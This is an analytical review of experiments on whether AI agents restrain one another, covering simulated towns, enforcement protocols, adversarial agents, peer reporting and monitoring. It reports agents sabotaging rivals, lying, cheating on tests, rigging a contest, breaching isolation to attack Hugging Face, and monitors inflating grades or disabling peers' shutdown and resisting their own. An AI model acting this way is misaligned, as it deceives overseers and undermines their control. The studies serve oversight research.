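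The percentages are the share of individual votes cast in favour, though Gizmodo treats them as the share of proposals that passed. The Claude town's 98% may overstate how much its agents agreed. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, and a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had backed it, so up to three opponents could have been too late to vote. The agents did use their powers, passing twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a requirement that public research claims be testable.

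Emergence AI ran each version several times and got the same general outcome each time, though the table shows only one run of each. To keep costs down, the company mostly used each developer's cheaper models, and all of them are now well behind the best.

### Same rules, different models

Because the towns differed only in their models, the models probably explain most of the difference in outcomes. In the Claude town, no agent robbed another or burned down a building in 15 days, though they could have done either without penalty. This is strong evidence that a lack of enforcement is not enough to make a society collapse.

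The Claude agents were less scrupulous about lying, which the crime count leaves out. Akkil and colleagues checked what agents said against the record of who held which credits. In the Claude town, they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none while it still had some to spend, more than in any other town. But one plea to five neighbours counted as five cases, so the 18 cases came from only a handful of episodes.

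In the mixed town, agents running on Grok broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them, which would be a case of agents checking one another without penalties. But part of the drop could come from Grok playing different characters. In its own town, Grok played all ten characters, including Anchor, whose instructions are to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. In the mixed town, Grok played only three characters, and Gemini played Anchor. Anchor's instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anchor committed only three violations when Gemini played it.

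Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents in the mixed town began to intimidate and steal, and suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, out of more than 4,000 actions. An agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the town library twice. Kade then sent one threat and stole from Flora twice. Retaliation explains these acts at least as well as a general decline in standards.

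These results cannot show what removing enforcement does, because none of the towns had any. With a police force, the Claude town might have done equally well and the GPT-5-mini town might have died out just as fast. Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment partway through in their fishing villages, but those agents used no language model. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of authority among language-model agents and finds none that withdrew enforcement during a run to see whether compliance recovered.

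One study let agents choose between a group that punished free-riders and a group that did not. Models trained to reason joined the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the other group and cooperated. When agents choose their own group, differences between the groups may reflect which agents joined each one more than the effect of punishment.

### What killed the agents

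The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day (183 in four days for Grok, 683 in 15 days for Gemini). The Gemini town lost nobody, even though it lasted almost four times as long, so the table doesn't show that violence destroyed the Grok town.

The comparison is imperfect because crime in the Gemini town increased over time, while the Grok town was violent from the start. By a rougher count that included failed attempts and mentions of crimes, the Grok town had more than twice the Gemini town's total over the first four days. The Grok town also had fewer and fewer agents left to commit crimes. Still, heavy violence didn't necessarily lead to collapse.

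Crimes could not kill an agent directly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the logs and think the agents died because they ran out of energy. Crime could have contributed, because a thief could take up to ten credits and a fire closed a building for four hours. But the logs show that some agents died while they still held credits, which theft can't explain.

The GPT-5-mini town is an even clearer case. It had two crimes, and its agents failed to do what they needed to survive. In the rebuilt simulation, which ran five times faster, energy ran out in six simulated hours, which implies about 30 hours in the original. Each agent started with three credits. If each credit bought a full recharge, an agent that never earned more would have died after about five days. A town where hardly anyone earned credits would therefore die out about as quickly as this one did. Because credits came from votes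 among the agents, agents that could not organize themselves might also have had trouble getting the credits they needed to survive.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who work at the company CoordX, rebuilt the Grok town from the agents' instructions, the constitution and the logs, which Emergence AI had released without the simulation's code. The rebuilt town had the same ten characters, but it had 39 tools and ran for only two or three simulated days. All the agents used a newer Grok model because the original was no longer available. In the first two trial runs, every agent ran out of energy and died. The team then added paid work so that the results would depend on crime and not on starvation.

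Starvation still mattered, though. In the first of four studies, the team ran the town three times without enforcement and counted a run as a collapse if fewer than five agents survived. The run with the most crimes, 33, ended with seven agents alive. The other two collapsed, with only four crimes between them. The team also ran the town three times with every crime blocked, and one of those runs collapsed too, leaving three agents alive. In that run, agents had kept working but stopped recharging, even though they could afford it.

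In the second study, the simulation warned agents when their energy was low and automatically recharged any agent that ran out of energy but still had credits. With these safeguards in place, none of the five runs with blocking collapsed. Crime and death were most clearly separate in the fourth study, where no agent died in the five runs with crimes (71 crimes in total), while seven agents died in the 15 runs without crimes.

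These losses partly support the view that resources limit populations more than other agents do. But White's animals starve because good food is scarce, whereas many of these agents starved even though they had the means to recharge. The agents also didn't exhaust a shared stock, as fishing agents can. A monitor that watched only for crimes would have missed the starvation.

### Blocking crimes in advance

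The four CoordX studies cover 79 runs. The team had a stake in the results because two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, and all three designed the rules it uses to judge actions. They reduced the scope for bias by registering their predictions before each study and publishing every run.

One system records each agent's action as a signed entry, and a rule checks whether the entry is valid before the action takes effect. In the strict version, the rule blocked the tools for punching, intimidating, stealing and starting fires. Agents attempted these crimes 341 times in 18 runs and never succeeded.

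Punching was impossible in the town, so the absence of punches is little evidence about the agents. Their repeated attempts are more informative. In the first two studies, the system refused 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. Blocking prevented punches but did not make Anchor any less inclined to throw them.

Some runs allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. Even in the strict version, an agent could insult or mislead its neighbours with permitted tools. The team did not measure how often that happened or whether blocking got in the way of honest agents, though refusing four obviously criminal tools probably hinders them little. It would be harder to decide what to block in a real workplace, where deleting a file may be routine or disastrous.

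The first study also tested signing every action without refusing any, and this perfect record did not noticeably restrain the agents when nobody acted on it. The three runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 without the record, but the numbers varied so much from run to run that the difference means very little.

Emergence AI also argues that future systems need formally verifiable safety layers outside the models. Gizmodo points out that the company offers such a product. But the case for blocking known harms doesn't depend on either company's products. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that when one trusted party runs everything, a simpler central guard could do the same job.

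### Punishing crimes afterwards

The second study compared blocking with sanctions. Crime had gained the offender nothing of value in the original simulation, so the team first added rewards for it. Punching or intimidating someone now raised an agent's Influence, a score that determined its wages, and stealing earned it credits.

Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to an immediate sanction. In one version, reports succeeded at the rates at which police in New South Wales, Australia, take legal action over similar crimes. For a theft, this was about one time in five. In the other version, the signed record proved every genuine report. These are the totals over five runs of each version, split between Anchor and the other nine agents:

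| Version | Anchor's crimes | Other agents' crimes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without them because Anchor, an agent instructed to create conflict, committed more crimes. The other nine agents committed less than half as many crimes under sanctions, and fewer still when proof was certain. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as further conflict, so punishment may even have encouraged it.

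The sanctions themselves probably don't explain why the other agents behaved better, since very few reports succeeded, only 17 with uncertain proof and 11 with certain proof. The agents' instructions described the enforcement truthfully, so those with certain proof read that a reported crime was always proven. They may have responded to that statement. If so, this fits the earlier point that a monitor can deter violations it never catches. But the evidence is thin, since the number of crimes in a single run with certain proof ranged from 2 to 123.

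Few agents reported crimes in the second study because reporting meant walking to the police station. The third study let them report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. In that study, 42% of reports were proved without the signed record and 92% with it. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs, and there were 118 crimes in total with it and 154 without it.

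Anchor again committed most of the crimes, 233 of 272, and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to reoffend.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the sanctions left the main offender's behaviour unchanged, and they suggest that an agent's instructions may matter more than what happens to it. That is plausible, but their own figures offer a simpler explanation. For intimidation, the commonest crime, they estimate that an offence gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report cost 210. By the earlier rule of deterrence (p × F greater than g), intimidation stops paying when the chance of a sanction exceeds

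80/210 = 0.38

With a third of crimes reported, the chance of being penalized was at most about 0.33, even if proof was certain. The expected penalty was then 69 points, still less than the gain. With uncertain proof, it was only about 34. An agent that cared only about Influence would have kept offending in both versions.

The third study tested sanctions too weak to deter even an agent that weighed the penalty against the gain, mostly on one offender, Anchor, which had instructions to cause trouble. A more revealing test would double the penalty, or rewrite Anchor's instructions and change nothing else, but none of the four studies did either. Sanctions may work better when many agents are each slightly tempted to offend, and the drop in other agents' crimes hints that they do.

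Agents that reported offenders also risked retaliation. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in the third they committed 32. A punisher in a public goods game pays a token up front, but these reporters were harmed later and couldn't know in advance how badly. Blocking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting.

### When the enforcer cheats

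In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations. One of these, which had four members including Anchor, could also act as host for the whole town. The host kept the only log, judged complaints and ran the guard that blocked crimes.

In five runs with an honest host, no crimes succeeded. In five other runs, the host exempted its own agents from the guard and deleted their crimes from the log. Its agents then committed 71 crimes. None of the 42 complaints about them succeeded, but the host upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, more than half against members of its own organisation.

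This experiment is the closest the CoordX studies come to removing a check. It lifted the guard for only four agents, and did so from the start of each run, but it controlled for what the agents were told, which removal experiments easily get wrong. With both honest and dishonest hosts, the agents' instructions said that the system would refuse crimes. Any difference therefore came from the missing guard and what the agents learned from experience, not from being told they were free to offend.

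Removing the guard seems to have affected whether agents' crimes succeeded more than how often agents attempted them. With an honest host, agents attempted 69 crimes and the guard refused them all. With a dishonest host, they attempted 77, and 71 succeeded. These numbers are small, and nearly all the successes came from one agent with unusual instructions. But they suggest that counting how often agents run into a block can help estimate the effect of removing it beforehand. This wouldn't work for a monitor that deters agents from trying.

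The team then replaced the host with a record that all three organisations checked. An agent's action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. The dishonest organisation tried the same cheating again and approved its own agents' crimes 79 times, but the other two refused them every time.

The researchers themselves say that this outcome followed from the design. They also scripted the cheating, so the result can't show how often real hosts would be dishonest. The shared record does illustrate one way for competitors to monitor one another without a referee, which was a gap in Brin's proposal. A single honest organisation could block a crime by another, but a single hostile one could presumably block everyone else's legitimate actions too. The scripted cheat never tried this, and enforced the rules honestly on the other organisations' agents.

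The researchers expected the agents to adapt to a corrupt host by giving up on complaints or striking back, but the agents did neither. Agents in the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none succeeded. No agent proposed voting out a member of the host's organisation. Two simulated days may have been too short for the agents to draw conclusions about the host, but on this evidence an operator should not count on agents to notice and repair enforcement that has stopped working.

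### Three agents and one server

Agents in the simulated towns had many things to do besides fight. Anthropic studied a much narrower situation in which agents could not all succeed. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, in a different programming language. None initially knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and each model had 120 episodes.

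Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They stopped one another's programs, set these attacks to run automatically, locked one another's accounts, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each agent's defenses obstructed the other two, so the measures became steadily more aggressive.

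Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out. In passivity, every agent but one gave up. In a truce, all the agents agreed on a way to stop. In the fourth group, the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

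In many truces, agents realized that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologized in notes on the server, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not by itself make agents peaceful. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

This is a fairly direct test of the idea that rivals restrain one another. Every agent had two rivals with the same abilities and the same access to the server, so none started with an advantage. Among the older models, this balance led to an arms race that often ended with one agent in sole control, which is what Brin hopes competition will prevent. Mythos 5 nearly always made peace under the same balance, so the difference must come from the models. As in the simulated towns, the models' dispositions mattered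 more than whether checks were present.

Brin could fairly reply that he wants competition under rules, and this contest had none. The agents had no referee, no reputation to protect and no expectation of meeting again. They were also copies of one model, whereas he wants rivals that differ. The experiment is therefore evidence against unregulated rivalry between similar agents, but much weaker evidence about a well-run market. It gives clearer support to the view that rivalry itself can be the danger, since a single agent with one of these jobs would have had nobody to fight.

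Some Mythos 5 agents stopped fighting by creating a rule of their own. They held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave way. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust, and it won. Two agents therefore abandoned what their users had asked for because of a contest the users knew nothing about.

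No agent in this experiment could starve, but their fighting could damage the server they shared. If the fighting never stops, the server may be unusable for everybody, which is a collapse even though all three agents are still running. In a violent town, by contrast, crime can go on for weeks while everyone survives. A guard like the one in the CoordX studies could have refused the lockouts and limited the damage. But the program could be moved to only one language, and someone would still have had to choose it.

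## Whether keeping adversarial agents makes a deployed system more stable

If agents can't be relied on to check one another, an operator could add adversarial agents, whose job is to attack, exploit or contradict the others. Adversaries have worked well in training, where parasites improved evolving programs and specialist opponents improved game-playing ones. In a deployed system, however, they would be attacking something that people depend on.

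### Exploiters in training

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, in the strategy game StarCraft II. The game's strategies beat one another in loops, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a program that practises only against its own latest version can cycle through the same strategies. The Core War programs often did this when each had to beat only the latest winner.

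Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, who described the system in *Nature*, avoided this by training a league of agents. The main agents had to do well against everybody, including old versions of themselves, while the exploiters only had to find weaknesses. Some exploiters practised only against the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that the whole league handled badly. An exploiter could succeed with a trick that most opponents would easily defeat. A saved copy of that exploiter stayed in the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat the trick and keep practising against it. In smaller comparison runs, leagues without exploiters produced weaker main agents.

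AlphaStar used exploiter agents in training, but not when it played against people online. The main agents had already learned what they could from playing the exploiters. AlphaStar is therefore good evidence for attacking agents before release, but it gives no reason to keep the attackers afterwards.

Attacks are also less useful after release than during training. AlphaStar's main agents learned from every loss, but most deployed agents run on a model that no longer changes, so an attack that works once will keep working until somebody fixes the flaw. An adversary that disrupts a real market also harms its customers, whereas losing a practice game does almost no harm.

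Suppose that outsiders have a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw in the next year, which would cost the system's operator $100,000. An adversarial agent with a 50% chance of finding the flaw first saves $5,000 on average, if someone then repairs it. The agent is worth keeping if its running costs, the repairs and the damage it does total less than $5,000. Running it on a copy of the system removes most of the damage and keeps most of the saving. Attacking the live system makes sense only for flaws that a copy wouldn't reproduce, which might include many that arise only when thousands of agents interact.

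Agents trained against adversaries may also learn to expect exploitation and treat ordinary customers and competitors as exploiters. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson, who works on cooperative AI, describes how Claude behaved after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic blamed this training and some other training specific to business. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out both for Opus 4.8, though this doesn't show how much each had contributed.

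### Rivals as informers

An operator may not need to add adversaries, because rivals already have a reason to look for one another's faults. Brin's proposal relies on this. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested the idea in three simulated environments where agents could report one another for breaking the rules. In the first, agents wrote social media posts to market products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. In the second, chatbots competed in pairs to give users the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake. The researchers adapted the rules from real ones, including Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

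Half of the agents in each population were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt made some of these bad agents by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. For comparison, they fine-tuned the good agents on sound advice and secure code. They made other bad agents through instructions alone, which ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to misuse reports. The agents ran on Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, and each run lasted 15 rounds.

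At first, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, but they also filed false reports. In the social media and chatbot environments, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports, yet some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors.

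At the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. When a marketing agent disappears, its votes go to the others whether or not it was honest, so any competitor is worth accusing. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders.

That explanation fits the difference between environments, but the agents don't seem to have calculated their gains closely. If 16 agents share a fixed number of votes equally, removing one raises each remaining agent's votes by about 7%. With 64 agents, the gain is only 1.6%. Yet bad agents filed false reports at about the same rate in both cases. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust, or that false reports are worthwhile whenever the system allows them.

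Instructions could also override the incentive to be accurate. When Ye and Steinhardt told the bad agents to win aggressively, without mentioning reports, these agents made so many false accusations at the lake that most of the population was gone within three rounds, before the fish could run out. The enforcement system had caused a collapse, by the definition used for the simulated towns.

### Making accusers accountable

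Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The simplest was to have a small language model check the accused agent's recent actions and remove it only for a clear violation. This helped in every environment and against every kind of bad agent. But an agent whose accusation failed could make another one in the next round.

The next version also removed any accuser whose report failed the check. This discourages false reports, but it punishes an honest mistake as severely as repeated lying. It also punishes an honest accuser when the small model gets the answer wrong.

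The other two versions give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. If v is the number of its reports that a check has confirmed and f is the number that a check has rejected, the score is

ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporting agent's score to the suspicion against the accused and runs a check only when that suspicion reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a lower score needs others to make the same accusation. After the check, the system raises or lowers the scores of all the accusers depending on the result.

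An agent can game this simple score by mixing true and false reports. Two confirmed reports make up for one rejected report, so it could lie a third of the time indefinitely. In the final version, the first rejected report counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on. One rejected report now halves a new agent's score to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. After two rejected reports, it needs 18. Out of 100 reports, an agent can file 33 false ones and stay at 2/3 or above under the simple score, but only five under the escalating one.

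This table shows how well each rule separated bad agents from good ones when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove failed accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
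| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

At the same rate of catching bad agents, the best rule removed half as many good agents as the original. No rule was best in every setting. Removing failed accusers usually worked best against agents with instructions to misuse reports, which lied so often that they soon incurred the penalty, but it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent. Since operators seldom know what kind of adversary they have, this consistency probably matters more than the best result in any one setting.

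The escalating score gives false accusers' reports less and less weight but does not punish the accusers directly. They stay in the system and continue to earn, and the system removes them only if others report them for breaking the rules.

Any check looks more accurate in a population that is half bad than it usually would. Suppose a check catches 90% of bad agents and wrongly removes 5% of good ones. If 500 agents in 1,000 are bad, it removes 450 of them and 25 good ones. If only ten are bad, it removes nine of them and about 50 good ones. A deployed system in which most agents behave well would therefore need a much lower rate of false accusations than these experiments suggest.

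The reliability score also depends on agents being unable to start again under a new name. On Moltbook, where registered accounts averaged 88 per person, a discredited accuser could return at once with a new score of 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could also target the model that does the checking, but they did not test such attacks.

### Peers that copy the cheating they see

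A reporting system works only if agents that see a violation report it, but they may copy it instead. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions banned writing code just to pass particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

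Vaid then had another agent review the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the team's records went on to cheat, though nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected. Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, but also that they learn from the record how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution had failed.

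The reviewer was still very useful. If 34% of agents cheat and the reviewer lets through one cheat in 172, only about one submission in 500 is an accepted cheat. But an operator who looked only at accepted work would think that hardly any agents were cheating. If the operator then removed the reviewer as unnecessary, most of the cheats it had been catching would get through. Unlike a monitor that deters violations, Vaid's reviewer prevented the harm from cheating much more than it prevented cheating.

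Vaid also in effect tested keeping one bad agent in a large population. In 12 networks of 256 agents, one planted agent cheated in every round, and each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In a separate experiment with teams of 256 that had no earlier work to look at, only two of 159 agents cheated.

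The planted cheater may not explain the whole difference, because seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. But these results give no evidence that having a cheater present made the other agents more careful.

Other agents were less likely to cheat when an honest agent contradicted the cheater. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to two after two warnings. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12%, compared with 30% without them.

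After a warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record did not show whether it had. An agent kept to contradict others would therefore do most good if it could see work before the system accepted it. Later correction was less effective, but a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater still cut copying from 96% to 68%.

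### Peers that stay silent

Models differ greatly in how often they report a cheating teammate. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 31% of agents that expected an auditor mentioned a peer's cheating in their final report, compared with 29% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between models was far larger, with Claude Opus reporting the peer at least 90% of the time, Claude Sonnet 87%, and the other models at most 20%. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the exception in Vaid's experiments, where it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

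The largest known case of agents failing to check one another happened outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of these were trying to learn how the test was scored.

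OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and that some questioned whether it was ethical. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one.

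Individual agents sometimes objected. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the group for consent or a veto. A peer vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the proposer dropped it. So these agents could sometimes restrain one another, but hardly any tried to restrain the attack.

Some of the agents that considered alerting a human thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A clear way to report problems, with instructions to use it, might have led more of them to alert someone. In Ye and Steinhardt's environments, where agents had a reporting tool and instructions to report violations, the good agents used it honestly.

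The agents at OpenAI also had no reason to report one another, because one agent's success did not reduce another's score. They often helped each other, even at some risk to their own tasks. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents, by contrast, had too much to gain from accusing their rivals. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, training agents to work together may also make them poor at checking one another.

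These agents were not a representative group. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, so the incident provides little evidence about how well a dedicated monitor would have worked. It is still a good reason not to rely on ordinary peers to do a monitor's job.

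### Monitors that protect the agents they assess

An agent whose only job is to assess others may still be reluctant to harm them. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested seven models in a fictional company. One agent had to grade another's work or manage the files the other ran on. If the first agent did this faithfully, the company would shut the other down, and nobody told the first agent to prevent that.

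All seven models protected the other agent at significant rates, for example by raising its score or interfering with its shutdown. When Gemini 3 Flash had a good working history with a peer, it disabled the peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to do the task. The models gave some protection even to peers that had been uncooperative, but much more to those they had reason to trust.

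The size of these effects is uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports a replication with five of the models. In most scenarios, protection again increased with the quality of the relationship. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up.

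As a control, some runs of the replication had the agent grade a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between humans and AI agents. This makes it unlikely that the models were favoring AIs in particular. They may instead be reluctant to give a grade that leads to serious harm, as human managers often are.

Some critics think the models may have recognized that they were in a simulation, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*. In reply to another criticism, Potter said the team had described an outcome and never claimed that loyalty motivated the models. For an operator who relies on the grades, the models' motive matters less than the accuracy of the grades.

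These findings suggest some easy precautions, though the studies did not test them as remedies. An operator could use a monitor that has no history with the agents it assesses, since monitors protected agents more when they trusted them. Rotating monitors might help for the same reason. The operator could also avoid telling the monitor what happens to agents that get low grades, and have someone else decide whether to shut them down.

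A relationship with a peer may also make a monitor harder to switch off. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models faced decisions about their own shutdown. When a peer was involved, resistance rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are older models, and one of them gave unstable results in the other study. But the case for keeping an adversary depends partly on the operator being able to remove it if it does more harm than good, so removal should not require the adversary's cooperation.

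### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Even an impartial monitor adds little if it misses the same things as the monitors already in place. Suppose two monitors each miss a fraction m of violations, and let c be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent monitors to 1 for identical ones. The fraction that both miss is

m² + c·m(1 − m)

Two monitors that each miss 20% of problems together miss 4% if their errors are independent and 12% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, they miss 20%, because the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

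Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that language models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. This is a particular problem for monitoring, because a monitor that would have made the same mistake may miss it. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. He says that using different models is already common but using different families is not.

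The OpenAI investigation had a related problem. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. They found that these agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and worried that this made the summaries too charitable. They did not compare Sol with an unrelated model, which might have had the same weakness.

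A monitor can be effective even if it shares a model with the agents it monitors. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, and it still rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rule was explicit, and the violation was visible in a short piece of code. An agent can recognize that an action breaks a rule and take it anyway, so a copy of the agent with a different job can catch the violation. Shared errors are more dangerous when neither agent recognizes the error.

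### When competition becomes the problem

Competition can hurt agents' performance, which is a risk if an operator uses it to stop agents from protecting one another or staying silent. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) tested language models in debates where one agent's gain was another's loss. The agents turned on one another, their discussions drifted off topic and they did worse at the task. The debates went better when a judge gave objective feedback about the task.

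The result fits what happened in Ye and Steinhardt's environments. Agents that compete to defeat one another will attack whatever helps them win, which may not be a rival's mistakes. A debate about a factual question has a shared purpose that a market lacks, so the same level of rivalry might do less damage among traders. But rewarding agents for beating others is a worse way to find errors than rewarding them for being right.

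### Conditions under which an adversary helps

None of these studies compared the same deployed system with and without a well-designed adversary. But they suggest what such an adversary would need, and a simple calculation shows why it would need both rewards and independence.

Suppose an adversary receives a reward R for a correct accusation and pays a penalty F for a false one. If it thinks an accusation has a probability p of being correct, accusing pays when

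pR > (1 − p)F

or when p is greater than F/(R + F). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4, the adversary should accuse only when it is more than 80% sure.

Suppose the adversary is also a competitor, and that it gains 3 from any accusation, true or false, because the accused loses business while under suspicion. The adversary then expects to gain from accusing when p + 3 is greater than 4(1 − p), or whenever it is more than 20% sure. To bring the threshold back to 80%, the operator would have to raise the penalty from 4 to 19. It would be simpler to choose an adversary that gains nothing from its target's removal.

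A penalty that large also deters honest accusers. At a penalty of 99, an adversary with no competing interest would stay silent unless it was more than 99% sure, and many real faults would go unreported. Ye and Steinhardt's escalating score is one way to avoid this. An honest accuser loses some influence after its first mistake but stays in the system, while a dishonest one that repeatedly makes false reports soon becomes irrelevant.

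The calculation depends on someone being able to tell whether an accusation is correct. If nobody can, adversaries meant to be rewarded for accuracy are instead rewarded for persuading the judge. Adversaries are therefore most useful for finding faults that are easy to confirm once found, such as a program that crashes or a payment that doesn't match the invoice. They are less useful for questions of judgement, such as whether a sales message is misleading.

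Besides being financially independent, the adversary would ideally run on a model from a different family, have no working history with the agents it tests, and report to someone other than those agents' coordinator. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that noticed a problem and wanted to raise it sometimes turned to the message board, where the other participants were.

An adversary also needs limited powers. It should be able to start a check but not decide the outcome, unlike the dishonest host in the rebuilt town. If it attacks the live system, the operator can cap the damage each attack may do and keep a way to stop it that the adversary can't influence.

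An adversarial agent should probably also report its successful attacks in private. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat they could see even when it was labeled as rejected by a reviewer, so an adversary that demonstrated its exploits in a shared codebase could teach them to the other agents. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.
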